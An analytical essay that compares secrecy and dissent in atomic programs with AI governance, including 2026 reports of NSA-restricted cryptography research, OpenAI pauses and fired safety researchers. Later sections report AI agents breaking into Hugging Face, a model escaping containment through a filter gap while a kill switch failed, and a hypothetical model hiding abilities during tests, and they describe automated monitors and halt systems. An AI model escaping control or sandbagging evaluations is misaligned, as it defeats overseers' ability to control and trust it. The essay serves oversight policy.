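Most American government information stays unclassified until an authorized official decides that releasing it would damage national security. Restricted Data, by contrast, is secret from the start. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 applied the category to all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using it to generate power. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, called the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor the only US laws that set up a program to restrict the spread of information. The Department of Energy now runs the system for the whole government.

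Automatic secrecy covers dangerous discoveries that a scientist may make before any official knows enough to classify them. But it also keeps information secret when officials do nothing. A report on an accident at a plutonium plant can become secret automatically, simply because it describes how the plant works. In 1995 a National Academies review recommended the opposite rule, with the burden of proof on whoever wanted to classify something.

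Restricted Data even includes information produced by people who have never worked for the government. In 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the author said he had used only public sources. It dropped the case after others published similar information. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) examined Restricted Data together with secret patents and academic cryptography research, which is now the subject of a similar dispute.

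Officials divide secret work into compartments, and even people with a security clearance may see only what their jobs require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, considered this the heart of its security, because a spy in one compartment could steal only what was there.

Compartments can also keep people from learning of a danger. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos during the war, recalled that a colleague visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge and found workers handling uranium dissolved in water. The officers there knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but didn't know that water slows neutrons and that a much smaller amount in solution can therefore start a chain reaction. Feynman had to go to Oak Ridge and explain the physics before the plant could make its storage safe.

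### What Klaus Fuchs took

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with a British team. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, a month before its first test. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, closely copied that design. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated in 1951 that Fuchs and three other spies had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months.

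Eighteen months is a long time in an arms race, so the secret was worth protecting. But Fuchs had a clearance, and Oppenheimer had let scientists at Los Alamos discuss one another's work because he thought they would solve problems faster. Stricter compartments might have limited the theft, but they would also have caused more misunderstandings like the one at Oak Ridge. Hiding accidents from the public would not have affected the theft.

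The government also disclosed a good deal itself. Quist counts the Hiroshima bomb as the first declassification of atomic information. The Nagasaki bomb revealed that plutonium worked, and an official history, the Smyth Report, described the project in general terms in August 1945. Officials could evidently describe their work publicly without revealing how to build a bomb.

The case for secrecy is at least as strong for AI, since a thief who copies a model has the finished product. A dangerous finding can be even easier to steal. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that American intelligence officials fear China could steal unpublished code-breaking research from US labs, which largely oversee their own security.

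### The radiation experiments

News reports in late 1993 revealed that the government had sponsored experiments exposing people to radiation. President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which searched hundreds of thousands of pages of records. It released a 925-page report in October 1995 (AIP, *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments*, 1995).

The committee's most famous discovery was a memo of 17 April 1947 from Colonel O. G. Haywood of the US atomic commission. Haywood asked staff not to release any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and told them to classify such work as secret. The memo did not mention any foreign enemy. Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) reported that other documents showed officials also feared their tests would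 be halted.

According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, the declassification office at first counted routine checks on plant workers as human experiments under the order, along with accidents in which plutonium had entered someone's body. In May another colonel explained that the order covered only experiments that deliberately put material into people. So for about a month, an order meant to avoid embarrassment over hospital patients also covered the records that showed whether the plants were safe.

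Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, in most cases without telling them what it was. They wanted to learn how quickly the body gets rid of plutonium so that the program could protect its workers. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that the results became the basis for plutonium safety rules at many sites, yet the public could not obtain the report on the experiments until 1971. The experiments therefore helped make the program safer, while secrecy protected the people who had approved them from having to answer for it.

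*National Security and Governmental Prestige*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, explains that the Atomic Energy Commission's medical advisers secretly made informed consent one of the conditions for declassifying an experiment. Perversely, this made the mistreatment of a patient a reason to keep the experiment secret, and officials seem to have used the condition to hide some experiments.

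The committee accepted that some secrecy was justified and found that officials had very rarely classified the mere existence of research on people since about 1950. Presidents have limited classification to matters of national security since 1951, but officials found ways around the limit. They told people at meetings that information was not classified but should still be kept from the press. In some cases they denied that experiments had taken place or invented cover stories, including one for collecting the bones of stillborn infants.

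A law forbidding an AI program from classifying information because it is embarrassing would probably fail in the same way unless someone outside the program could read the documents. The committee thought the secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation. This is partly a judgement about trust, which can't be measured like a radiation dose, but the committee had heard from many of the people affected.

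### Downwind of the Nevada tests

The US atomic commission began testing bombs in Nevada in January 1951 and exploded about 100 in the atmosphere there by 1962. Before the first test, it distributed a handbill saying it expected no danger outside the bombing range. In a 1957 booklet, it told people living nearby, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out."

In May 1953, an Atomic Energy Commission nuclear test known as Harry dropped fallout on St. George, Utah, where officials advised people to stay indoors and had cars washed. Several thousand sheep died in the region that spring. The commission publicly blamed malnutrition and other ordinary causes, and when ranchers sued, a judge accepted that explanation. In 1982 the same judge ruled that the government had deceived his court, but a higher court overturned the ruling.

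The commission did give some people outside the program useful warnings. After fallout fogged film at Kodak's factory in New York State, it agreed to tell film manufacturers in advance about tests and where fallout was likely to go. It did not give dairy farmers similar help, although cows that eat contaminated grass pass radioactive iodine into their milk, and the iodine collects in children's thyroid glands. Later government studies estimated, with a very wide margin of error, that the Nevada tests had caused tens of thousands of thyroid cancers across the country. The commission could have used the same fallout forecasts to warn parents when to keep their children off fresh milk.

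The commission had legitimate secrets in Nevada, including bomb designs, but it could have told families what dose they might receive without revealing those secrets. Its officials worried instead that frank warnings would turn people against the tests, which the officials thought the country needed. In 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent for failing to warn and monitor people, but an appeals court ruled in 1987 that the law protected such decisions from lawsuits. Congress apologized and created a compensation program in 1990.

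The Joint Committee's record complicates the case for giving secrets to a trusted few. The committee had a legal right to know about the tests, and in 1957 it held useful public hearings at which scientists disagreed about fallout. But the tests had been going on for six years by then, and the committee continued to support them. Its members knew more than the rest of Congress, yet they did not demand for the people of Utah the advance warning that Kodak had obtained by complaining. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments also found that officials had often failed to keep adequate records of people's exposure. Declassification could not supply measurements that were never taken, and decades later many people who had lived downwind still doubted that they had heard the whole story.

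### The Windscale fire

On 10 October 1957, workers at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, found a fire in a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. They had been heating its graphite to release built-up energy, a routine but poorly understood procedure. They put the fire out with water the next day. Radioactive iodine had already drifted over nearby farms, and the authorities banned the sale of milk from an area that grew to about 200 square miles.

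The UK Atomic Energy Authority appointed an inquiry under Sir William Penney, who ran its weapons laboratory. He delivered his report on 26 October, 16 days after the fire was discovered. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan admired its honesty but would not publish it. He was trying to persuade the United States to share nuclear weapons information with Britain again, and he feared that members of Congress would refuse if they read how badly the reactor had been run. The government published a summary in November that blamed poor instruments and staff mistakes. It released the full report in January 1988.

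Macmillan had a national interest in mind, but he wanted to hide a failure from an ally rather than a design from an enemy. The United States was deciding whether to trust Britain, and its legislators had a strong reason to want the report, which described how the British handled dangerous material.

The authority learned from the accident despite the secrecy. It never restarted either of the two Windscale reactors, and it reorganized its safety work within two years. The people who needed the report had it, which is a fair defense of secrecy. But nobody outside could check whether the authority had drawn the right conclusions, and the operators spent 30 years under suspicion while the public had only a summary of their working conditions. The inquiries into NASA's accidents, by contrast, let outsiders dispute the official explanation within months.

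### India's safety survey of 1995

In India, the regulator itself tried to expose dangers. In March 1993, a fire at the Narora power station left a reactor without electricity for about 17 hours. A. Gopalakrishnan, who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board that year, ordered a survey of every installation run by the Department of Atomic Energy. His staff finished it in 1995 and listed about 130 safety problems, 95 of them urgent. According to Gopalakrishnan, the department's own studies had identified some of these problems in 1979 and again in 1987.

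The department classified the survey as secret. Gopalakrishnan left office in 1996 and began to criticize the department publicly. Two civil society groups, the People's Union for Civil Liberties and the Bombay Sarvodaya Mandal, then asked the Bombay High Court to order the government to release the survey. They argued that citizens could not exercise their rights without knowing about dangers to their lives. The government cited the 1962 atomic law, which allowed it to restrict information about nuclear plants, and said publication would help India's enemies.

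The High Court refused to order disclosure, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in January 2004. The judges accepted that citizens have a right to information but held that Parliament could limit it for national security. They also gave great weight to the government's view of what would harm security.

The government's argument was plausible, because India's civilian and military nuclear work overlapped, and a detailed account of leaks or stored fuel might help another country estimate how much plutonium India had. But people near a power station could still have learned from a list with those details removed whether its emergency cooling worked. The survey had reached the chairman of India's atomic commission, who was responsible for the plants it criticized. No independent body had both the clearance to read it and the power to order repairs. In 2000 the government went further and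 removed the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre at Trombay, which does weapons work, from the board's jurisdiction.

### Three kinds of secret

An AI program would have secrets about how to build its models, how they failed and who decided what to do. Thieves and rival governments mostly want to know how to build them. People in danger need to know about the failures, while legislators and courts need to know who made the decisions. In the atomic cases, officials often used the good reasons for hiding a design to justify hiding failures and decisions too.

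| Case | What officials withheld | Kind of secret | Who outside the program knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium bomb, 1945 | The design that Fuchs stole | How to build it | A few political leaders |
| Radiation experiments | What doctors did to patients, and who approved it | Failure and decisions | Nobody with the job of protecting the patients |
| Nevada fallout | Doses and doubts about safety | Failure | The Joint Committee; film makers received forecasts |
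| Windscale, 1957 | The full inquiry report | Failure and decisions | The prime minister and a few ministers and officials |
| India's survey, 1995 | About 130 safety problems | Failure, perhaps mixed with weapons information | The prime minister's government, but no independent inspector |

Secrecy can sometimes protect safety and hide a failure at the same time. An accident report may describe the machine in enough detail to help someone copy it, and AI makes this problem worse. Suppose a model learns to hide dangerous abilities during a test. A full account would help other developers check for the same behavior, but it might also help someone train a model to do it. The program could write two versions from the start, one for cleared inspectors and one for everyone else.

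Decisions are usually the easiest to separate from technical secrets, since the name of the official who approved a training run would seldom help anyone build a model. A program would have a hard time justifying, on security grounds, withholding such facts from a committee with security clearance.

### The cryptography dispute

A dispute in December 2026 shows how difficult these choices can be when the finding itself is dangerous. Cryptography is the mathematics that protects things such as bank logins and private messages on the internet. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two new attacks its researchers had found with an AI model. One weakened a proposed digital signature method, the other worked against a simplified version of a common cipher, and neither threatened a system in use.

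The labs shared later discoveries only with the government. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told two agencies that they were advancing much faster than expected. One was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and the other was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI for the government. The labs had not broken the encryption in general use but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, VandeHei reports.

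The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to a *New York Times* report described in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Unnamed sources told Reuters that Anthropic had been holding back since October and that Google's work nearly stopped in November (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). They also said the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these requirements would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

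The public heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency did not describe the discoveries or say which systems they affected (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

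The day before, the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that labs should continue the research, though she supports holding back a discovery while engineers repair the systems it threatens. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If the labs stop trying, she argues, rivals may find the same weaknesses first, since nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on it. The labs cited her with approval in their statement, which suggests that they were less comfortable with the NSA's request than they could say.

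Others disagree about how much the government should control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was right for the government to decide who sees such work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. A Reuters source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Restricted Data has the same effect on a private physicist. But few physicists outside government could study bombs in 1946, whereas cryptographers work at universities all over the world.

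Whether secrecy protects safety depends largely on how long the secret would last. Geo News reports that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new cryptography in the first half of 2027, and less capable organizations will surely take longer. If a rival could repeat the discovery in three months, the secret would not last long enough for most users to change their systems. Secrecy could still be worthwhile if it gave the most important users a head start, but then warning them would matter more than keeping the secret.

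The NSA and the labs have the better argument about keeping the methods of attack secret. Publishing them now would help criminals much more than it would help a bank, which can switch to safer cryptography without knowing how the old kind fails. The warning of 2 December did quite well at describing the danger without revealing how to carry out the attacks. Its timing is harder to judge. The labs and the government had been talking since the summer, but without the dates of discovery, outsiders can't tell how long they knew before they warned everyone else. Publishing those dates might give rivals a slight hint about how hard the work was, but it would also show whether officials had acted promptly.

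Secrecy about the decisions has the weakest justification. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government's handling of the encryption findings looks smart. The reviewers may well have been right about every model, but outsiders can't tell whether they stopped a model because it was dangerous, because a rival company complained or because the NSA wanted its abilities for itself.

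The NSA also has a conflict of interest that resembles a dual mandate, since a weakness that endangers American banks may help it read foreign messages. It kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for about five years for its own use. It warned Microsoft only after someone stole its tool for exploiting the flaw, and Microsoft issued a repair in March 2017. Two months later the WannaCry attack used the stolen tool to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. An agency that sees every new weakness first should not alone decide when to warn the owners of vulnerable systems.

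### What would settle the question

Supporters and critics of secrecy could test their views by comparing four dates for each serious incident: when the program learned of the danger, when a cleared outside body received the report, when the people at risk heard about it, and when someone fixed the problem. Critics would have a much weaker case if secret programs reported and fixed failures about as quickly as open ones. But if reports regularly stopped at the head of the program, as India's survey did, supporters would have to explain how secrecy had made anyone safer.

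The atomic cases support critics of secrecy more than its defenders, but they are a biased sample. People remember the failures that officials hid, while a danger that a secret program reported and fixed would attract no attention. A fair test must also include routine reports.

In 1988 Congress created a safety board for American nuclear weapons sites. Its inspectors have clearances, work at secret plants and write regular reports that the board publishes. These reports can describe a faulty fire system without revealing how to assemble a warhead. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that restricted the board's access, and Congress responded the following year by strengthening the board's legal right to it.

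Congress could ask when its intelligence committees first heard of the cryptographic weaknesses and of the models the administration had held back. Those committees have the same right to information that the Joint Committee had, but the labs' statement mentions only the government in general. The committees could hear the answers in private and publish the dates once the affected systems are safe.

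An outside body needs prompt reports as much as it needs access. Operators of American power reactors must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency. A similar deadline would suit an AI program whose model had escaped its test environment, because the model could copy itself to other computers before a committee could meet. Engineers would have to report directly to the outside body, without waiting for the program head's approval, and that body would need people on duty who could understand the report. Auditors could later compare the time of each report with tamper-proof computer logs.

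## Whether objections from inside can change or stop a program

Admirers of India's commissions expect a head of government who hears directly from a program's experts to take their objections seriously. Critics of the dual mandate want someone who can block a plan even when the head of government supports it. In most of the well-documented atomic cases, the experts were able to present their objections but did not change the decision.

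### The hydrogen bomb decision

On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. During the war, scientists at Los Alamos had suggested a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "super". In this weapon, an atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, and adding more deuterium would make the explosion bigger, with no upper limit. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, thought that his memorandum to his fellow US atomic commissioners had started the debate over building the super.

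The commission asked its scientific advisers about the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October under Robert Oppenheimer, with eight of its nine members present. In their report, they supported other nuclear weapons work, urging the commission to study ways of producing more fissile material and to step up work on tactical atomic weapons. They gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, but none of them would endorse a high-priority effort to build it.

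They objected partly on technical grounds, because the only way to find out whether a design would work was to build a bomb and explode it. They also objected on moral grounds, because a bomb of that size would mainly kill civilians. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi would have made the promise depend on a Soviet one, though they called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

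The commissioners usually decided on new weapons themselves after consulting the Department of Defense. They thought the "Super" bomb was too serious for that and passed the question to the president. David Lilienthal, the chairman, sent Truman their memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal 1949), in November. He and two other commissioners advised against building the bomb "at this time". Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

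The memorandum also warned Truman that the Joint Committee would not wait long. Some members had just returned enthusiastic from visits to Berkeley and Los Alamos, and the chairman, Senator McMahon, planned to call the full committee together within weeks. Another member, Senator Edwin Johnson, had already mentioned the superbomb on television.

McMahon then wrote to Truman. His best argument was that the advisers contradicted themselves by calling the hydrogen bomb uniquely terrible while saying that atomic bombs were a sufficient answer to it. By his figures, a hydrogen bomb that destroyed 1,000 square miles would destroy as much area as about 143 atomic bombs. He pointed out that the commission's plans had assumed a hydrogen bomb by about 1958 and that nobody in authority had protested. He wrote that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the hydrogen bomb first.

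Truman asked Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defense for a joint recommendation on the hydrogen bomb. They brought it to him on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. Lilienthal had signed it but began to explain his doubts. Truman asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb, was told they could, and said that the United States had no choice. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) told the public that the commission would continue its work on "all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter to Lilienthal that day, Truman (1950) ordered the commission to find out whether the bomb was feasible. The letter also restricted any further official information about the bomb, although the advisers had asked for a public explanation of what it would do.

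Truman also ordered the State and Defense departments to review American strategy. According to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the officials who proposed the review worried that a program to learn whether the bomb was feasible might prejudge "the more fundamental decisions" that were supposed to come later. They were right to worry, because Truman had also ordered work to start at once on the rest of the weapon and the means of carrying it, as Foster later recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. The problem would be worse in an AI program, because training a model to find out whether it is dangerous is most of the work of building it.

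Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, concluded decades later in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically correct. They were certainly right to doubt the existing design. Calculations in 1950 suggested that it would probably fail, and only a new idea the next year rescued the project. But they thought the Soviets might well need more than a decade, and the Soviets tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the Americans. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness. So Truman may have been right to overrule his advisers. But it matters for accountability that he did not have to give an answer to any of the eight advisers and three of five commissioners who had objected.

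### Oppenheimer's security clearance

The two commissioners who had disagreed with the majority became the commission's next two chairmen, Dean in 1950 and Strauss in 1953. Oppenheimer left the advisory committee in 1952 but remained a consultant with access to secret information. In November 1953 William Borden, the Joint Committee's former staff director under McMahon, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access, and the commission suspended his clearance in December.

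Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives, whom the commission had known about when it cleared him in 1947. He had also lied to security officers in 1943 about an attempt to get information for the Soviets. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged other scientists from working on it.

A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearance, so they could not read secret files that the commission's lawyer could. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and passed reports of his talks with his lawyers to Strauss. The board found him loyal and discreet, yet voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four to one. Henry Smyth, who had also voted against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, dissented.

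The majority said it was judging Oppenheimer's character and associations, and that his advice on the bomb had played no part. Some members may have meant it, since his 1943 lie would trouble any security officer. But the commission voted on 29 June, one day before his contract was due to end. It could have let the contract lapse and never consulted him again. A public finding against him did much more to destroy his influence, and it showed other scientists what could happen to them.

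In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary vacated the decision. Granholm (2022), in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, said the process was flawed and broke the commission's own regulations. The correction came 68 years after the decision, too late to help him or anyone who might have wanted his advice.

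A clearance system gives a program unusual power over a critic, because the program can withdraw the critic's clearance without dismissing the critic or proving a crime. The critic can then no longer read new results, and former colleagues break the law if they discuss them with the critic. Many critics also lose their jobs, because the work requires a clearance. Officials can then truthfully say that the critic no longer knows the facts. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance.

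Programs need a way to act on suspicion, as the case of Klaus Fuchs showed, but it is dangerous to let officials judge a critic who has embarrassed them. Strauss had argued with Oppenheimer for years before voting on his clearance. If the NSA starts to require clearances for AI research on cryptography, it will gain the same power over scientists who have never worked for the government.

### Gofman and Tamplin

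John Gofman, a physician and chemist, and Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, had a better chance than Oppenheimer of reaching the public, because little of their evidence was secret. In 1963 the US atomic commission asked Gofman to set up a biomedical program at Livermore, a laboratory the University of California ran for the commission. His job was to study what radiation does to people.

In October 1969 Gofman and Tamplin told a scientific meeting in San Francisco that the official limit on public exposure was far too high. They calculated that if everyone in the country received the permitted average dose, it would cause about 16,000 extra cases of cancer a year. They soon raised the estimate to 32,000 deaths and asked the commission to cut the limit to a tenth.

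The commission replied that nuclear power exposed the public to only a tiny fraction of that dose. This was true, and it fairly answered anyone who thought people were already dying in such numbers. But it was also a good argument for a lower limit, since the industry could evidently meet one. The Joint Committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, was openly hostile to the two men. Tamplin soon lost most of his staff, and Gofman left the laboratory in 1973 after the commission cut off his research funding. Officials denied punishing anyone.

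The rules changed anyway. In 1971 the commission proposed design standards that would hold the dose to a reactor's neighbors to about a hundredth of the old limit. The next year a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that if the whole population were exposed at the average limit, between 3,000 and 15,000 people a year would die of cancer. That was well below the Livermore figure, but the committee still found the limit unnecessarily high. The two scientists had exaggerated the number of deaths but were right that the limit was too high. They lost inside the laboratory, but they succeeded in the end because other scientists could check their work and Congress could hear them in public.

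### Sarabhai and the Indian test of 1974

In India the most important doubter was Vikram Sarabhai, who became chairman of the country's atomic commission in May 1966, shortly after a Chinese nuclear test had brought attacks in Parliament on the government's policy. Within a week of his appointment he told reporters that a bomb without a defense system was a "paper tiger". He also doubted Homi Bhabha's claim, made on the radio in 1964, that a bomb would be cheap. According to a recollection that Ji cites, Sarabhai compared this to quoting a price for two yards of cloth without counting the cost of a mill.

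Prime Minister Shastri had authorized a study of a nuclear explosion under Bhabha, and Sarabhai stopped the study. He could do this because he had inherited all of Bhabha's official power, and Ji finds that the prime minister's secretariat helped protect his authority from outside challenge. A cautious chairman could therefore hold back a weapon under the same structure, which critics blame for giving one man too much control. But some scientists at Trombay kept working quietly on the physics, and nothing bound the next chairman to Sarabhai's policy.

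Vikram Sarabhai, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, died in December 1971. His successor, Homi Sethna, and the new director at Trombay, Raja Ramanna, both supported a test, and Indira Gandhi let them prepare one in 1972. The final decision came in early 1974 at meetings of about half a dozen people, which Ramanna later described in his memoirs. P. N. Dhar, the prime minister's principal secretary, strongly opposed the test because it might harm the economy. His predecessor, P. N. Haksar, thought the time was wrong. Ramanna said it was too late to postpone, and Gandhi told them to go ahead.

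The device exploded under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. By most accounts the foreign minister had about two days' notice and the defense minister heard afterwards. Canada, which had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, ended its nuclear help, and exporting countries agreed to restrict sales. India's power program suffered for decades, so Dhar's worry was sound. His objection reached the prime minister without anyone softening it, as admirers of a short chain of command would hope. The test went ahead anyway, and neither Parliament nor most of the Cabinet had a chance to consider his objection.

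### What gave an objection force

The cases differ in four kinds of protection that a program can give its critics.

| Who objected | Right to be consulted | Freedom to publish | Protection from dismissal | Stop authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific advisers, 1949 | Advisory role set by law | No | Fixed terms | None | Truman overruled them |
| Three US commissioners, 1949 | Yes | No | Fixed terms; removal only for stated causes | Usually, but they passed the decision up | Truman overruled them |
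| Oppenheimer as consultant, 1953–54 | Only when officials asked | Not on secret matters | None | None | Lost his clearance |
| Gofman and Tamplin, 1969–73 | No | Yes | Weak | None | Lost staff and money; limits fell |
| Sarabhai, 1966–71 | Yes | Partly | None | In practice, yes | Held back the bomb while in office |
| Dhar and Haksar, 1974 | At the prime minister's choice | No | None | None | Gandhi overruled them |

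Being consulted was the most common protection and the least useful by itself. Truman, Gandhi, and the managers who asked Thiokol's engineers for advice before the Challenger launch all heard objections and were free to ignore them. Unless objectors had the authority to stop the work, their influence depended on whether the leader wanted to listen. Publishing objections worked better, but it was slow, and the people who did it suffered badly for it.

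Sarabhai's authority to stop work was effective immediately, but he held it through his job and it ended when he died. To last longer, such authority would have to belong to an office with its own rules, and the officeholder would need some protection from dismissal. The US commissioners of 1949 came closest to this, since they usually decided on new weapons themselves and the 1946 Act let the president dismiss them only for stated causes. But they left the decision on the hydrogen bomb to Truman, so their case doesn't show how well authority combined with job protection works when officials use it.

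### Should elected leaders be able to overrule experts?

Defenders of Truman's decision can say that the system worked as a democracy should. Nobody had elected Oppenheimer or Fermi, and their main objection was moral and political rather than scientific. The commissioners told Truman that the decision was his, and Smyth admitted his "lack of special competence" in questions of war and diplomacy. If six scientists could have blocked the hydrogen bomb for good, they would have set national defense policy for 150 million people who could not vote them out.

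This argument is strong when the dispute is over a program's goals, but much weaker when it is over a fact, such as whether a seal leaks in cold weather or whether a model has deceived its testers. Winning an election gives a leader no special insight into such facts. Disputes often involve both, since a leader may accept the engineers' estimate of the risk and still think the launch is worth it. A program could deal with this by letting a safety officer halt work until the head of government personally lifts the halt. The elected leader would still make the final decision but could not later claim to have been unaware of the objection.

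Voters also need to know about an objection before they can judge the leader who rejected it, but the advisers' full 1949 report stayed secret until after Truman's death. The democratic argument does not justify what Strauss did to Oppenheimer either, because a leader who is free to overrule an expert does not need to ruin him.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

Private AI labs have recently had to work out who can stop which activities. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI halted its most capable models in any research run that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement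 learning run stayed on hold, partly because a new model, Astra, might be capable of critical cyberattacks.

The same announcement set out a rule that any state program could copy. If automatic monitors detect that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule requires the people who want to continue to show that nothing is wrong, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to show that a launch was unsafe. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors.

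The new safeguards did not prevent a second incident. On 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet, and the company's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October. It was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. That month the company also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported.

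OpenAI has also built a central system that, according to its *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself breaks down. No atomic or space agency could stop its work so fast. But the 35 seconds start only when the company itself decides to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had both slowed some work but that neither was stopping. Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the behavior that might call for a pause.

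These pauses were costly and probably sincere, but they were voluntary, and both came after models had already got out. Efforts to make such safeguards binding stalled in September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The roundup also describes an Anthropic researcher's public resignation over the danger of extinction, news of which spread widely online. Anthropic's chief executive then published an essay urging the industry to slow down. The resignation may have prompted the essay, although he could already have been planning it.

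On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. The company said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

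Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because the evidence is the sensitive information itself. Oppenheimer's case had the same problem, since it is very hard to tell a security charge from a punishment for dissent when only the accuser can show the file. Either way, the remaining researchers now have reason to be careful about what they tell an outside investigator.

### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

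American law protects many workers who report a crime by their employer. It protects AI researchers much less, because the dangerous practices that worry them are often legal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to promise never to criticize the company. The law offered him little help, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public.

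Congress was still considering federal proposals in August 2026. One bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect AI workers who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law. California's narrower law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for safety when they report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to certain people within the company. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The law gives less protection to engineers who don't work on safety, though they may be the first to notice something odd. Even under a good law, retaliation still has to be proved, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can do this when the employer gives another reason for the dismissal.

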